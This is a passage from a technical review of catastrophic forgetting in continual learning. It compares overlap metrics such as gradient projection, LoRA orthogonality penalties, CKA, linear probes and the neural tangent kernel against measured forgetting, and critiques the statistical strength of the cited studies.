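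The optimiser can also undo the protection. Many methods subtract some of the gradient along old tasks' directions and pass the rest to Adam. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so if a method halves the gradient along an old direction, the denominator eventually halves too and the step returns to its original size.

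More generally, if a method removes a share α of the gradient, the step becomes 1/(1 − α) times as large as it would be with the original denominator. For α = 0.5 the predicted factor is 2, and Hu, Yu and colleagues measured 2.14. The calculation is exact only when the old direction corresponds to a single weight. When the old direction involves several weights, Adam's step can have a component along it even if the method removes that component from the gradient completely. For example, a gradient of (1, −2) is perpendicular to the old direction (2, 1), but Adam's first step has the same size for every weight, so it lies along (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (2, 1).

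To test the explanation, Hu, Yu and colleagues used the projected gradient for the step but the original gradient for the denominator. In a language model with 256 million parameters that learned eight kinds of text, forgetting was 12.6 units with ordinary training, 11.0 with standard projection and 9.1 with the changed denominator. When they kept standard projection but rescaled its denominator to match the smaller steps, forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.4. This is strong evidence that the step size caused most of the difference.

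On a sequence with high overlap between tasks, standard projection methods had forgetting scores of 12.5 to 12.8, barely better than the 13.2 of ordinary training. The changed denominator alone was worse, at 14.1. Combining it with a rule that weakens the protection as overlap rises gave the best result, 9.4. So weakening the protection of shared directions reduced forgetting for the tasks that shared the most of them.

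### The cost of forbidding overlap

If two tasks need similar changes to the model, an orthogonality constraint removes the part they have in common. Liu and colleagues call this the "Orthogonality Dilemma". They measure the share of a task's unconstrained update, by squared norm, that lies in the input directions of earlier adapters, which is the share a strict constraint discards.

In one experiment, T5-large was trained with and without O-LoRA's penalty, using one task order and one random seed. The penalty reduced the part of the updates shared with earlier adapters from 5.1–5.6 percent to 0.5–0.6 percent. Removing the penalty raised forward transfer, which measures how well the model does on the next task before training on it, from 43.7 to 49.5. The overlap was small even without the penalty. The earlier adapters supplied 10 to 30 of the layer's 1,024 input directions, so chance alone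 would give an overlap of about 1 to 3 percent, and the penalty pushed it below that level.

Either a small part of the update was unusually valuable for transfer, or the penalty affected training in some other way. Liu and colleagues do not report forgetting for this pair of runs, so the experiment shows a drawback of the penalty but not whether it reduced forgetting.

ELLA penalises overlap selectively. Das Biswas and colleagues add up all the earlier updates, multiply the sum entry by entry with the new update, and penalise the squared result. The new update to a weight then shrinks from G to

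G / (1 + λE²)

where E is the size of the accumulated earlier change to that weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a weight that earlier tasks changed by 2 gets a fifth of its desired update, while a weight that they changed by 0.1 gets 99 percent. The reasoning is that large changes hold knowledge specific to one task, while small ones are more general and safe to reuse.

On the four text-classification tasks, ELLA reached 79.9 percent with T5-large and O-LoRA reached 71.6 percent. With LLaMA-3.1 8B, they reached 77.6 and 69.5 percent. These gains support selective penalties, but they do not test the assumption that small changes are the safe ones. The size of ELLA's advantage is uncertain because O-LoRA scored 75.8 percent on the same four tasks in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

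### Shared weights instead of shared directions

*Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (2024) argues that methods should aim to avoid collisions, in which two tasks change the same weights, instead of aiming for orthogonality. Its method, N-LoRA, makes updates sparse so that most weights stay unchanged.

Avoiding collisions is a stricter requirement than orthogonality. Updates that never collide are always orthogonal, because every product in their inner product is zero. But updates of (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of weights are orthogonal and collide, since each changes both weights. Avoiding collisions still does not guarantee that old outputs stay the same. In the example from Heidari and colleagues, e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ change different weights, but the new adapter reverses the answer.

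N-LoRA improved accuracy while producing fewer collisions, greater orthogonality and smaller subspaces. Because all three changed together, the result does not show that collisions matter most. Liu and colleagues found that N-LoRA scored higher than O-LoRA on the four tasks with T5 (78.8 percent versus 75.8 percent) but lower with Llama-2-7B (73.9 percent versus 77.0 percent). On the 15-task sequence with Llama-2-7B, N-LoRA scored more than 10 points lower.

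On TRACE, a benchmark that includes code and mathematics, N-LoRA forgot less than O-LoRA with the same Llama model (backward transfer of −1.6 against −3.6), but its overall score was nearly the same (44.0 against 44.2). Sparse updates may therefore reduce forgetting partly by limiting what the model learns. Forgetting scores do not measure this limitation, which is called intransigence.

### Similar retention at different overlaps

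Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026), in *CRMA*, measured both overlap and retention in Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to answer factual questions about dogs, which it did with 86 percent accuracy. They then continued training on one of three other tasks and projected the new gradients away from the first task's subspace. Overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between adapters that they had trained separately:

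| Second task | Overlap with the dog questions | Accuracy on the dog questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cats | 0.61 | 74% |
| Advice about dogs | 0.46 | 76% |
| Questions about cars | 0.38 | 78% |

Retention fell only slightly as overlap rose, but each figure comes from a single run. In a smaller model the order reversed, with 44 percent accuracy after the cat questions and 36 percent after the car questions. All the authors work for ModelBrew AI, which has a patent pending on the CRMA adapter.

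The training also replayed old examples, penalised changes to important weights and used the earlier model's outputs as a guide, each of which reduces forgetting by itself. Projection removes the shared directions, so we would also expect roughly equal retention if the projection worked. The results therefore provide little evidence about how overlap affects forgetting in a model without these protections.

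Nayudu and colleagues also tried a gentler projection that removes only part of the shared component. Compared with full projection, it improved retention by 8 points after the car questions but reduced it by 4 points after each of the other two tasks. The stronger protection of full projection therefore worked better at higher overlap. Hu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite when they weakened protection for overlapping tasks. The disagreement could be due to chance, since there was only one run for each pair.

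## Feature similarity as a sign of lost ability

The overlap metrics in the LoRA experiments compare the directions that different tasks use. Other metrics compare a network with an earlier version of itself. Researchers run the same inputs through the network before and after it learns a new task, and measure how much its features (the activations of a layer) change. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. If the features for old inputs keep the same arrangement, the network should still be able to tell those inputs apart, so researchers often interpret a fall in CKA as forgetting.

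### How CKA compares features

Suppose n inputs pass through a layer with p units. Let X be the n × p matrix of activations before the new task and Y the matrix for the same inputs afterwards, each with its column means subtracted. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs, so it records which inputs the layer represents alike. CKA equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is written out as one long vector. It is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to scale.

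Rotating, reflecting or reordering the features, or scaling them all by the same factor, does not change CKA. Most other invertible linear maps, such as stretching a single feature, do change it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this because, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can generally turn any set of features into any other. A measure that ignored all such maps would then give every pair of networks the same score.

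A small example shows how CKA can fail to reflect ability. Four pictures show a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. One feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the other is 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The output layer classifies the animal by the sign of the first feature and the setting by the sign of the second.

| Change to the features | CKA | Original output layer | Retrained output layer |
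|---|---|---|---|
| Both features change sign | 1.00 | Every answer wrong | Every answer right |
| The animal feature grows tenfold | 0.71 | Every answer right | Every answer right |
| The setting feature disappears | 0.71 | Setting lost | Setting lost |
| The setting feature disappears, but the animal feature was ten times larger to begin with | 1.00 | Setting lost | Setting lost |

The second and third changes have almost the same CKA, although one is harmless and the other destroys half of what the layer had learned. In the last row, CKA is 0.99995 because high-variance features dominate the score.

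### What linear probes find

A linear probe directly tests what information the features contain. Researchers freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on its features with the old task's data, and measure the classifier's accuracy. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi et al., 2022) defines representation forgetting as the fall in probe accuracy after a network learns something new. As the paper notes, shuffling a network's features would remove no information, but it would ruin the network's accuracy because the output layer would read the wrong features.

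In one experiment, a standard ResNet-18 image classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with no protection against forgetting. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, but a probe trained on its features after the last task still reached 64.8 percent. Replaying a small store of old images raised the final accuracy by 40.5 points but the probe accuracy by only 11.2. The output layer had therefore lost much more than the features.

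Davari, Asadi and colleagues also compared probes with CKA in a two-task experiment on CIFAR-10, using the CKA values that Ramasesh and colleagues had measured in the same setup. The ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85 to 64 percent. These are some of the results by block, a group of layers, with higher numbers closer to the output:

| Network and block | CKA | Change in probe accuracy (points) |
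|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 0 | 0.97 | +1.1 |
| ResNet, block 3 | 0.78 | −1.1 |
| ResNet, block 4 | 0.31 | −1.1 |
| ResNet, block 5 | 0.22 | −5.7 |
| VGG, block 2 | 0.85 | −2.9 |
| VGG, block 3 | 0.66 | −6.1 |

Within each network, blocks with lower CKA tended to lose more ability. But the ResNet's blocks 3 and 4 lost the same amount at very different CKA values, and VGG's block 3 lost slightly more at a CKA of 0.66 than the ResNet's block 5 did at 0.22. CKA also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a change helped the old task, as in block 0, or hurt it. Some of the disagreement could come from differences between the two teams' training runs.

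CKA also differs from a probe by design, because a retrained classifier can undo any invertible linear map of the features, while CKA counts most such maps as change. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and Sohn, 2025) proposed a distance closer to what a probe measures. It is the largest error that remains on any old input after the best linear map from the new features back to the old ones. This distance tracked representation forgetting well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on ImageNet.

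However, Kornblith and colleagues' objection applies here. Kim and colleagues' default network has 8,192 features per layer, but each of their CIFAR-100 tasks has only 1,000 training images. With more features than images, some linear map could generally remove the error completely, so the measured distance may depend on how the researchers fitted the map.

### Whether unused knowledge counts as forgotten

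If a probe can recover an old skill that a network no longer shows, the network can be described as having forgotten the skill or as having only lost access to it. In *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) choose the second description, calling the problem a failure of access and not a destruction of knowledge. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 77 to 9 percent. With a retrained output layer, accuracy averaged about 70 percent over the ten checkpoints, even though CKA in the last group of layers had fallen to 0.49 by the end.

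They also found that recovery fell as the features rotated away from their original subspace. The correlation between the mean principal angle and recovered accuracy was −0.86. But this comes from ten checkpoints of a single network. The angle grew steadily over training, so anything else that changed during training could explain the correlation. Their regression on three variables explains 82 percent of the variation in recovered accuracy, but one is a linear probe's accuracy, which is nearly the same quantity as recovered accuracy. The angle's coefficient in that regression is slightly positive, whereas the correlation was negative.

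High probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network remembers the task. A probe on a network that had never seen the task could also do well, because features from other tasks are often useful. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore divide the loss by what the network gained from the task in the first place:

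relative forgetting = (accuracy after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy after the task − accuracy before it)

For example, suppose a network's accuracy on a five-class task rises from 20 to 75 percent during training and later falls to 22, while probe accuracy rises from 50 to 72 percent and falls to 51. The network has lost about 96 percent of its gain and the probe about 95 percent. The absolute losses are 53 and 21 points, which makes forgetting seem much smaller in the features.

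Hess and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned 19 tasks from MiniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Except for the first few tasks, the features lost almost everything they had gained from a task, as the outputs did. To explain the exception, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, a probe for the missing task did almost as well on this network as on the original one. Most of what the original network seemed to remember could therefore also be learned from other tasks. Trivedi and Melwani measured recovery only for the first task, so part of their 70 percent may have come from the nine later tasks.

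Feature forgetting also hurt performance on new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and combined the features of all the copies. The combined features worked substantially better than the final network's features on a task that none of the copies had been trained on. Forgetting had therefore slowed the growth of generally useful features.

Whether unused knowledge counts as forgotten depends partly on how hard it is to recover. Someone with no data from the old task can't train a new output layer, so for them the skill is gone, but someone with a few examples may be able to recover it. Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained a network with a loss that groups images of the same class together, then used five stored images per class to build a new classifier at the end. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0 percent, close to the 52.1 percent from replaying five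 images per class throughout training. Losing information is therefore different from losing accuracy, and CKA can track one without tracking the other.

### A small change in features with a large loss

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, found severe forgetting with only a minor change in CKA. They trained a semantic segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class, on 15 kinds of object and then on five more. Some images in the second stage still contained the old objects, but the labels marked those objects as background.

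Networks trained with EWC and MAS, two methods that penalise changes to important weights, ended with scores of 28.1 and 30.6 percent on the original classes, against 55.7 percent for a network that learned everything together. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the area that either covers, and averaged over classes.

To find where the loss occurred, Kalb and Beyerer passed the new network's activations at one layer into the next layer of the old network. If the old network still works with these activations, they have not changed in a way that affects its performance. In the deeper layers of the encoder, the first part of the network, the combined network kept about 90 percent of the original score with either method. In the decoder, the part that turns features into labels, the score dropped sharply. With MAS, the old network still recognised people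 and horses when given the new network's features from layers up to 17, but labelled them as background when given the features from layer 18.

CKA showed much less change in the decoder than this test did. Unlike CKA, the test also penalises harmless rotations that the new network's later layers could correct. But the new network mislabelled the old objects, so the change was harmful here. When the researchers changed the loss so that background pixels could also belong to old classes, the sharp drop at layer 18 disappeared for MAS. Scores on the original classes rose to 48.2 percent for EWC and 45.8 percent for MAS.

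Much of the forgetting thus came from a specific change that made the model classify old objects as background. A small change can cause a large drop in performance if it is in a direction the output depends on, just as a short update can cause forgetting if it follows a sharply curved direction of the old loss.

### A large change in features with little loss

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained ResNet-18 on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each and replayed stored images from the old tasks. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the features of individual images kept changing. By the end, an image's features correlated much less with the features it had after the first task.

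The arrangement of the images relative to each other was more stable. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between one task and the next, and about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 more tasks. Much of the drift was therefore consistent with changes such as rotation, which move every feature vector but preserve the distances between them. CKA is a better proxy here than a direct comparison of feature vectors, which would suggest much more forgetting.

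Even so, these networks had good retention at a CKA of 0.7. In the first stage, CKA between neighbouring tasks was only about 0.64. The same value could accompany serious forgetting in a network without replay, so no fixed CKA threshold can show that a skill is lost.

Si and Qin also tried to stop the drift by adding a penalty that held the features of some first-task images in place during replay. The penalty applied to the feature vectors themselves, not to CKA. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and kept accuracy on the first task stable, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Replay was already protecting the old task, so reducing the drift mainly made the network less able to learn. Drift was a poor proxy for forgetting even before anyone optimised it, since the features had been changing without much forgetting.

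### Changing CKA while behaviour stays the same

CKA would be a risky training target if its value could change without any change in what the network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this can happen, both mathematically and experimentally, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*.

Their main theorem compares a set of features with a copy in which some of the points have moved a distance c in one direction. Let ρ be the share of points that stay in place. As c grows, CKA between the two sets approaches

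ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √d

where m is the mean of the points that stay, x is a point in the original set, and d estimates how many dimensions the features effectively occupy. In the example with cats and dogs, stretching the animal feature moves the cats away from the dogs. Half the points stay, m has length 1, the average squared length is 2 and d is 2, so the limit is 0.71. The two animals become easier to separate, yet CKA falls.

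Moving a single point can have an even larger effect. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 10 and an outlier whose original features had typical length, the limit is about 0.0003, even though the features of the other 9,999 images are unchanged.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved some of the features in its last hidden layer in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original features quickly fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could label both sets with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving the features of just one image also lowered CKA, but only when they were moved very far.

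In another experiment, they trained a network to change its CKA. They started with a classifier that had 85.9 percent accuracy and used a loss with two terms. One kept the outputs close to those of the original network, and the other pushed the CKA values between its layers towards chosen targets:

| Training target | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| High CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
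| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the grid of CKA values look like a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy. In the network trained for high CKA between all layers, training had moved the representations of a group of images from one class far away from the rest. This is the method their theorem describes, although the training objective did not specify it.

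These experiments show that training can break the link between CKA and behaviour, which a Goodhart failure requires. But they compared layers within one network, so they do not test CKA as a measure of forgetting. A test for continual learning would train a network to keep CKA high between its old and new features, then check whether it forgot less.

### CKA and forgetting in CLIP

The strongest evidence for CKA comes from *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026). CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", which is called zero-shot classification. Training CLIP on one task usually makes it worse at classifying other kinds of image.

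Xia trained CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photos of cat and dog breeds. The 48 core runs covered both datasets, two methods (training the whole image encoder or training LoRA adapters), four learning rates and three random seeds. Xia then repeated the grid, with the analysis unchanged, on two held-out datasets, DTD (textures) and GTSRB (traffic signs), for another 48 runs.

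Xia compared several proxies for retention, the percentage of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 that remained after training. Xia measured each proxy against the original CLIP. CKA and the other feature measures need only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task, and no data from the tasks that CLIP might forget.

Another proxy was attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the parts of an image. Xia originally expected heavy training to concentrate attention and cause forgetting. The table gives Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two quantities rank the runs in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

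| Proxy | Core runs | Held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Change in the output features | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative change in the weights | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Size of the change in attention entropy | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Change in attention entropy, with its sign | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CKA was already this accurate after the first of six training epochs, with a correlation of 0.96 on the core runs and 0.94 on the held-out ones. Testing the model on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images at that point gave a correlation of 0.97, so CKA did nearly as well as a direct test of the lost ability.

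Attention entropy looked much better within a single configuration, meaning one dataset and one training method. Its correlation with retention averaged 0.86 in absolute value. But the sign differed between configurations, with more widely spread attention accompanying less forgetting in some and more in others. When the sign had to be chosen in advance, the average fell to 0.39, compared with 0.79 for CKA.

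Xia traced the sign to the last six of the model's twelve blocks and suggested that it depends on the task. In this account, attention spreads out on textures and satellite images because useful evidence is everywhere in the image. It narrows on pets and traffic signs because they occupy one place. This explanation correctly predicted the direction for most held-out configurations. Attention in the late blocks spread out in seven of eight configurations on DTD and in none of eight on GTSRB.

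Attention entropy can change by nearly the same amount in two models with very different retention. On EuroSAT, it rose by 0.99 percent with full training and 0.98 percent with LoRA, but retention was 41.2 percent with full training and 86.4 percent with LoRA. CKA did differ between the two models, at 0.80 and 0.90 respectively. Across datasets, however, a higher CKA did not always correspond to higher retention. Full training on Pets led to a CKA of 0.68 and retention of 21.8 percent, while full training on GTSRB led to a CKA of 0.71 and retention of 7.0 percent.

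### Choosing a run by its proxy

Correlations over all the runs include some easy comparisons. With full training on EuroSAT, retention fell from 55.0 percent at the lowest learning rate to 3.7 percent at the highest, and a proxy can rank such runs correctly just by detecting how much the model has changed. In practice, someone would choose among models that all perform well on the new task. Xia therefore took the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy and recorded the retention of the run that each proxy preferred:

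| How the run was chosen | Retention |
|---|---|
| Smallest change in output features | 56.9% |
| Highest CKA | 50.1% |
| At random, on average | 41.2% |
| Smallest change in attention entropy | 24.0% |

Choosing runs by attention entropy was worse than choosing at random, although the size of the entropy change had a correlation of −0.84 with retention over all the core runs. This is probably because the change passes through zero. With full training on EuroSAT, attention spread out at the lowest learning rate and narrowed at the highest. At some rate in between, the two effects nearly cancel, so a heavily changed model can have almost the same entropy as before. This is a proxy mismatch, because the choice was among existing runs and could not alter how entropy related to retention.

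The failure did not recur on DTD, where selecting by attention entropy or by CKA gave the same run. Selecting by weight change on DTD gave a run with 23.0 percent retention when 86.2 percent was available, a selection regret of 63 points. On EuroSAT, CKA was only 9 points better than a random choice, and the change in output features did better than CKA despite having a lower overall correlation.

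The statistical evidence that CKA is a better proxy than the others is also limited. The three seeds of a configuration are not independent tests, so Xia calculated uncertainty from 16 combinations of dataset, method and learning rate. CKA's advantage over signed attention entropy was 0.60, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.95. The data did not show whether CKA was better than the change in output features or the change in weights.

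All the runs used one family of models, started from the same model, trained for only six epochs, and replayed no old data. CKA may have worked well because the runs with the largest feature changes also had the most forgetting. Replay can break that relationship, as it did for Si and Qin, so a mixture of runs with and without replay would be a harder test of CKA.

Xia did not train any run to raise CKA. A penalty for low CKA would apply only to the few hundred target images used to calculate it, so the model could preserve their arrangement while its features for other images changed. Xia found that averaging the original and fully trained weights raised retention on EuroSAT from 43.9 to 90.8 percent and lowered accuracy on the new task from about 97 to 94.5 percent. But averaging moves all the weights back towards the original model, so this result does not show that raising CKA by itself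 would prevent forgetting.

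## Experiments that measure or vary overlap directly

The correlation between CKA and retention in the CLIP experiments can't show whether the feature changes caused the forgetting. Two other kinds of study provide better evidence for overlap. Some derive an overlap metric from the equations of training and check its predictions. Others deliberately change the overlap and measure the effect on accuracy.

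### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network has a single output f(x), and let ∇f(x) be its gradient, which lists how much the output changes with each weight. If the output on a training input b is too high by r, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηr∇f(b). The output on another input a then changes by approximately

−ηr ∇f(a)·∇f(b)

The inner product ∇f(a)·∇f(b) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how strongly a training step on b affects the output on a. With a learning rate η = 0.1, a residual r = 0.5 on b and a kernel value of 2, the output on a falls by 0.1. Unlike a principal angle, the kernel has a sign and depends on the lengths of the gradients.

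For two tasks, the kernel values for every pair of old and new inputs form a coupling matrix, K_AB. Doan, Abbana Bennani and colleagues introduced it in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020). If the gradients stay fixed during training, the coupling matrix also gives the effect of a whole training run on the old outputs:

change in old outputs = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

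Here r_B contains the model's errors on the new task before it trains on it. K_BB holds the kernel values between the new inputs, and its inverse accounts for how the new examples affect one another. In the linear model with one example per task, K_AB is cos θ, K_BB is 1 and r_B is y₁ cos θ − y₂. The formula then gives cos θ · (y₂ − y₁ cos θ), whose square is the forgetting F.

Doan and colleagues used a closely related expression mainly to bound the size of the change. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) use it to predict which outputs will change. Their prediction requires inputs from the old task and labelled data from the new one, but no training on the new task.

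The formula is exact when training minimises squared error and changes only a final linear layer on fixed features. In that setting, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.994 for a ResNet-18 and within 0.0001 of 1 for two larger image models. It was also above 0.99 for small networks that Hidekel and Raviv trained from scratch on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, which each divide ten classes into five tasks.

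### How well the coupling predicted forgetting

Hidekel and Raviv also reduced the coupling matrix to one number, its Frobenius norm, and compared it with forgetting across task pairs. They define forgetting as the shift in the network's outputs on old inputs, and this shift does not always reduce accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 on Split-MNIST but only 0.36 on Split-CIFAR-10.

They attribute the weaker result to changes in the kernel. The approximation uses gradients from before the new task, but training changes the features and therefore the gradients. To measure this change, they tracked the output directions that were most vulnerable according to the old task's kernel. Over the later tasks, these directions rotated by an average of 25.9 degrees on Split-MNIST and 34.0 degrees on Split-CIFAR-10, where the network was convolutional.

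This may not be the whole explanation, because the full formula still predicted the direction of the change well on Split-CIFAR-10. The norm of K_AB leaves out the errors r_B, which depend on the new labels. In the linear model, changing only the labels could take forgetting from almost nothing to a great deal.

In another experiment, Hidekel and Raviv tested how much the errors matter by keeping the kernels for Split-MNIST and replacing r_B with random errors of the same total size. Four of the 500 output directions contained 90 percent of the real change, but it took 217 directions to contain 90 percent of the change predicted from random errors. The kernels are the same in both cases, so a metric based on the kernel alone cannot distinguish them.

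The correlations are also less certain than their p-values suggest. Hidekel and Raviv ran ten task pairs with three random seeds each and counted 30 measurements, which gives p < 10⁻¹⁰ for Split-MNIST. But the three runs of each pair use the same images and classes, so they are not independent observations. The CLIP experiments have the same problem.

By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the Split-MNIST correlation of 0.88 is 0.76 to 0.94 with 30 independent observations and 0.55 to 0.97 with ten. For the Split-CIFAR-10 correlation of 0.36, the interval with ten observations is −0.37 to 0.81. The coupling probably predicts forgetting on Split-MNIST, but it is uncertain whether it predicts forgetting less well on Split-CIFAR-10.

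### Geometry conflict in language models

In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for geometric predictors of forgetting in larger models. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 14 academic subjects in turn, using four continual-learning methods.

Their metric compares the matrices ΔᵀΔ of two updates, which record the input directions that each update Δ uses and how strongly it uses them. For two rank-one updates of equal length whose input directions are at an angle θ, the metric reduces to

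geometry conflict = 1 − |cos θ|

Orthogonal updates therefore have the highest possible conflict, although the usual argument is that they interfere least. The main text reports correlations with forgetting as absolute values, so it doesn't show which way each relationship runs. The appendix gives the signs, but codes forgetting as a negative number. The table reverses them, so that a positive correlation means more forgetting:

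| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Size of the merged update | 0.64 |
| Geometric gap between task updates and the model's accumulated change | 0.59 |
| Size of the latest update | 0.48 |
| Geometry conflict between pairs of task updates | −0.30 |

The negative correlation supports the usual argument, because less overlap between updates was associated with less forgetting. But the correlation's confidence interval extends to zero, and its sign differed between training methods.

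Wang, Yang and colleagues emphasise the gap between task updates and the model's accumulated change, and conclude that forgetting occurs when the two are incompatible. But the gap depends on size as well as direction. If the accumulated change points in exactly the same directions as a new update but is ten times larger, their formula gives a gap of 0.80 instead of 0. The gap may therefore have predicted forgetting partly because the accumulated change grew during training. The size of the merged update alone correlated slightly more strongly with forgetting than the gap did.

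Comparing individual pairs of tasks was much less useful. Across 1,820 pairs, no pairwise measure of subspaces, gradients or geometry conflict had a correlation above 0.04 in absolute value with the immediate change in the old task's score. In one run, learning mathematics lowered the history score by 12.9 points at a conflict of 0.12, but lowered the biology score by only 9.1 points at a conflict of 0.82.

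### Changing the names in new facts

In all these comparisons, task pairs with different overlap also differ in other ways, such as difficulty. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by choosing the overlap themselves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on invented facts about which country a place is in, then tested it on real places whose countries it had known before this training.

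Some of the invented names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two intermediate conditions, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any training, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented names and of real cities. They then trained a model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

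| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The four conditions ranked in the same order by forgetting as by overlap. This would happen by chance only once in 24 times, and other experiments in the paper support the result. When Kaplan and colleagues increased the number of facts to a million, forgetting reached about 40 points with realistic names but only about 4 with random identifiers. At that scale, forgetting with realistic names was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

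When forgetting correlates with overlap across existing task pairs, the high-overlap pairs may simply have had old tasks that were easier to forget. In this experiment, the old facts, the question and the number of new facts were the same in every condition, and the model learned all the new facts each time, so something about the names must have caused the difference. The result also counts against the idea that the model forgets because it runs out of capacity, since learning a million facts about random identifiers caused little forgetting.

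The model's internal features changed as we would expect from interference. During the first pass through the data, the representations of known places shifted by about 5 percent (one minus cosine similarity), whether the model was learning random identifiers or realistic names. After that, the shift stayed near 5 percent for random identifiers but grew to about 11 percent for realistic names.

The experiment still doesn't fully isolate overlap, because changing a name changes more than its similarity to real cities. Random identifiers may also be easier to tell apart, so the model might learn them with smaller weight changes. The researchers fixed the training settings but not the size of the resulting update.

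The experiment also changed the overlap by changing what the model learned, whereas an orthogonality penalty keeps the new task and forces its update in a different direction. Learning about less similar places reduced forgetting, but this doesn't show that a penalty would make "Bergadena" as harmless as a random identifier.

### Overlap, update size and margin

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has a key vector k, and each answer y has a direction u_y. The memory is a matrix that maps each key to a score for every possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

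One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × u_y·(u_a − ū) × ρ

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction weighted by the model's current probabilities, and ρ is the inner product of the new and old keys. The first two factors set the scale of the update and ρ is the overlap. Whether the old answer survives also depends on its margin, the gap between its score and that of the next-best answer.

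For example, suppose the model gives Milan a score of 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, so the margin is 2. It then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4. If all keys have length 1 and Italy's score doesn't change, Greece's score for Milan rises by 4ρ. With an overlap of ρ = 0.71, Greece's score for Milan reaches 5.84 and the model places Milan in Greece. The answer stays correct if the overlap is 0.45, because Greece's score reaches 4.8.

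When the model learns many facts with different answers, their effects partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate probability of forgetting an old fact:

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is the margin, d is the dimension of the keys, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Since g is a decreasing function, forgetting rises with the learning rate and S, and falls with the margin.

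This formula predicts the order of the four conditions, but it fails across experiments of different sizes if we use the measured similarities as overlaps. For a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused about 4 points of forgetting and the realistic names caused 10.3.

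One possible reason is that all the model's representations share a common component, so a similarity of 0.45 means almost no effective overlap. If so, subtracting a baseline might fix the formula, much as an overlap score must be compared with chance. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict rankings.

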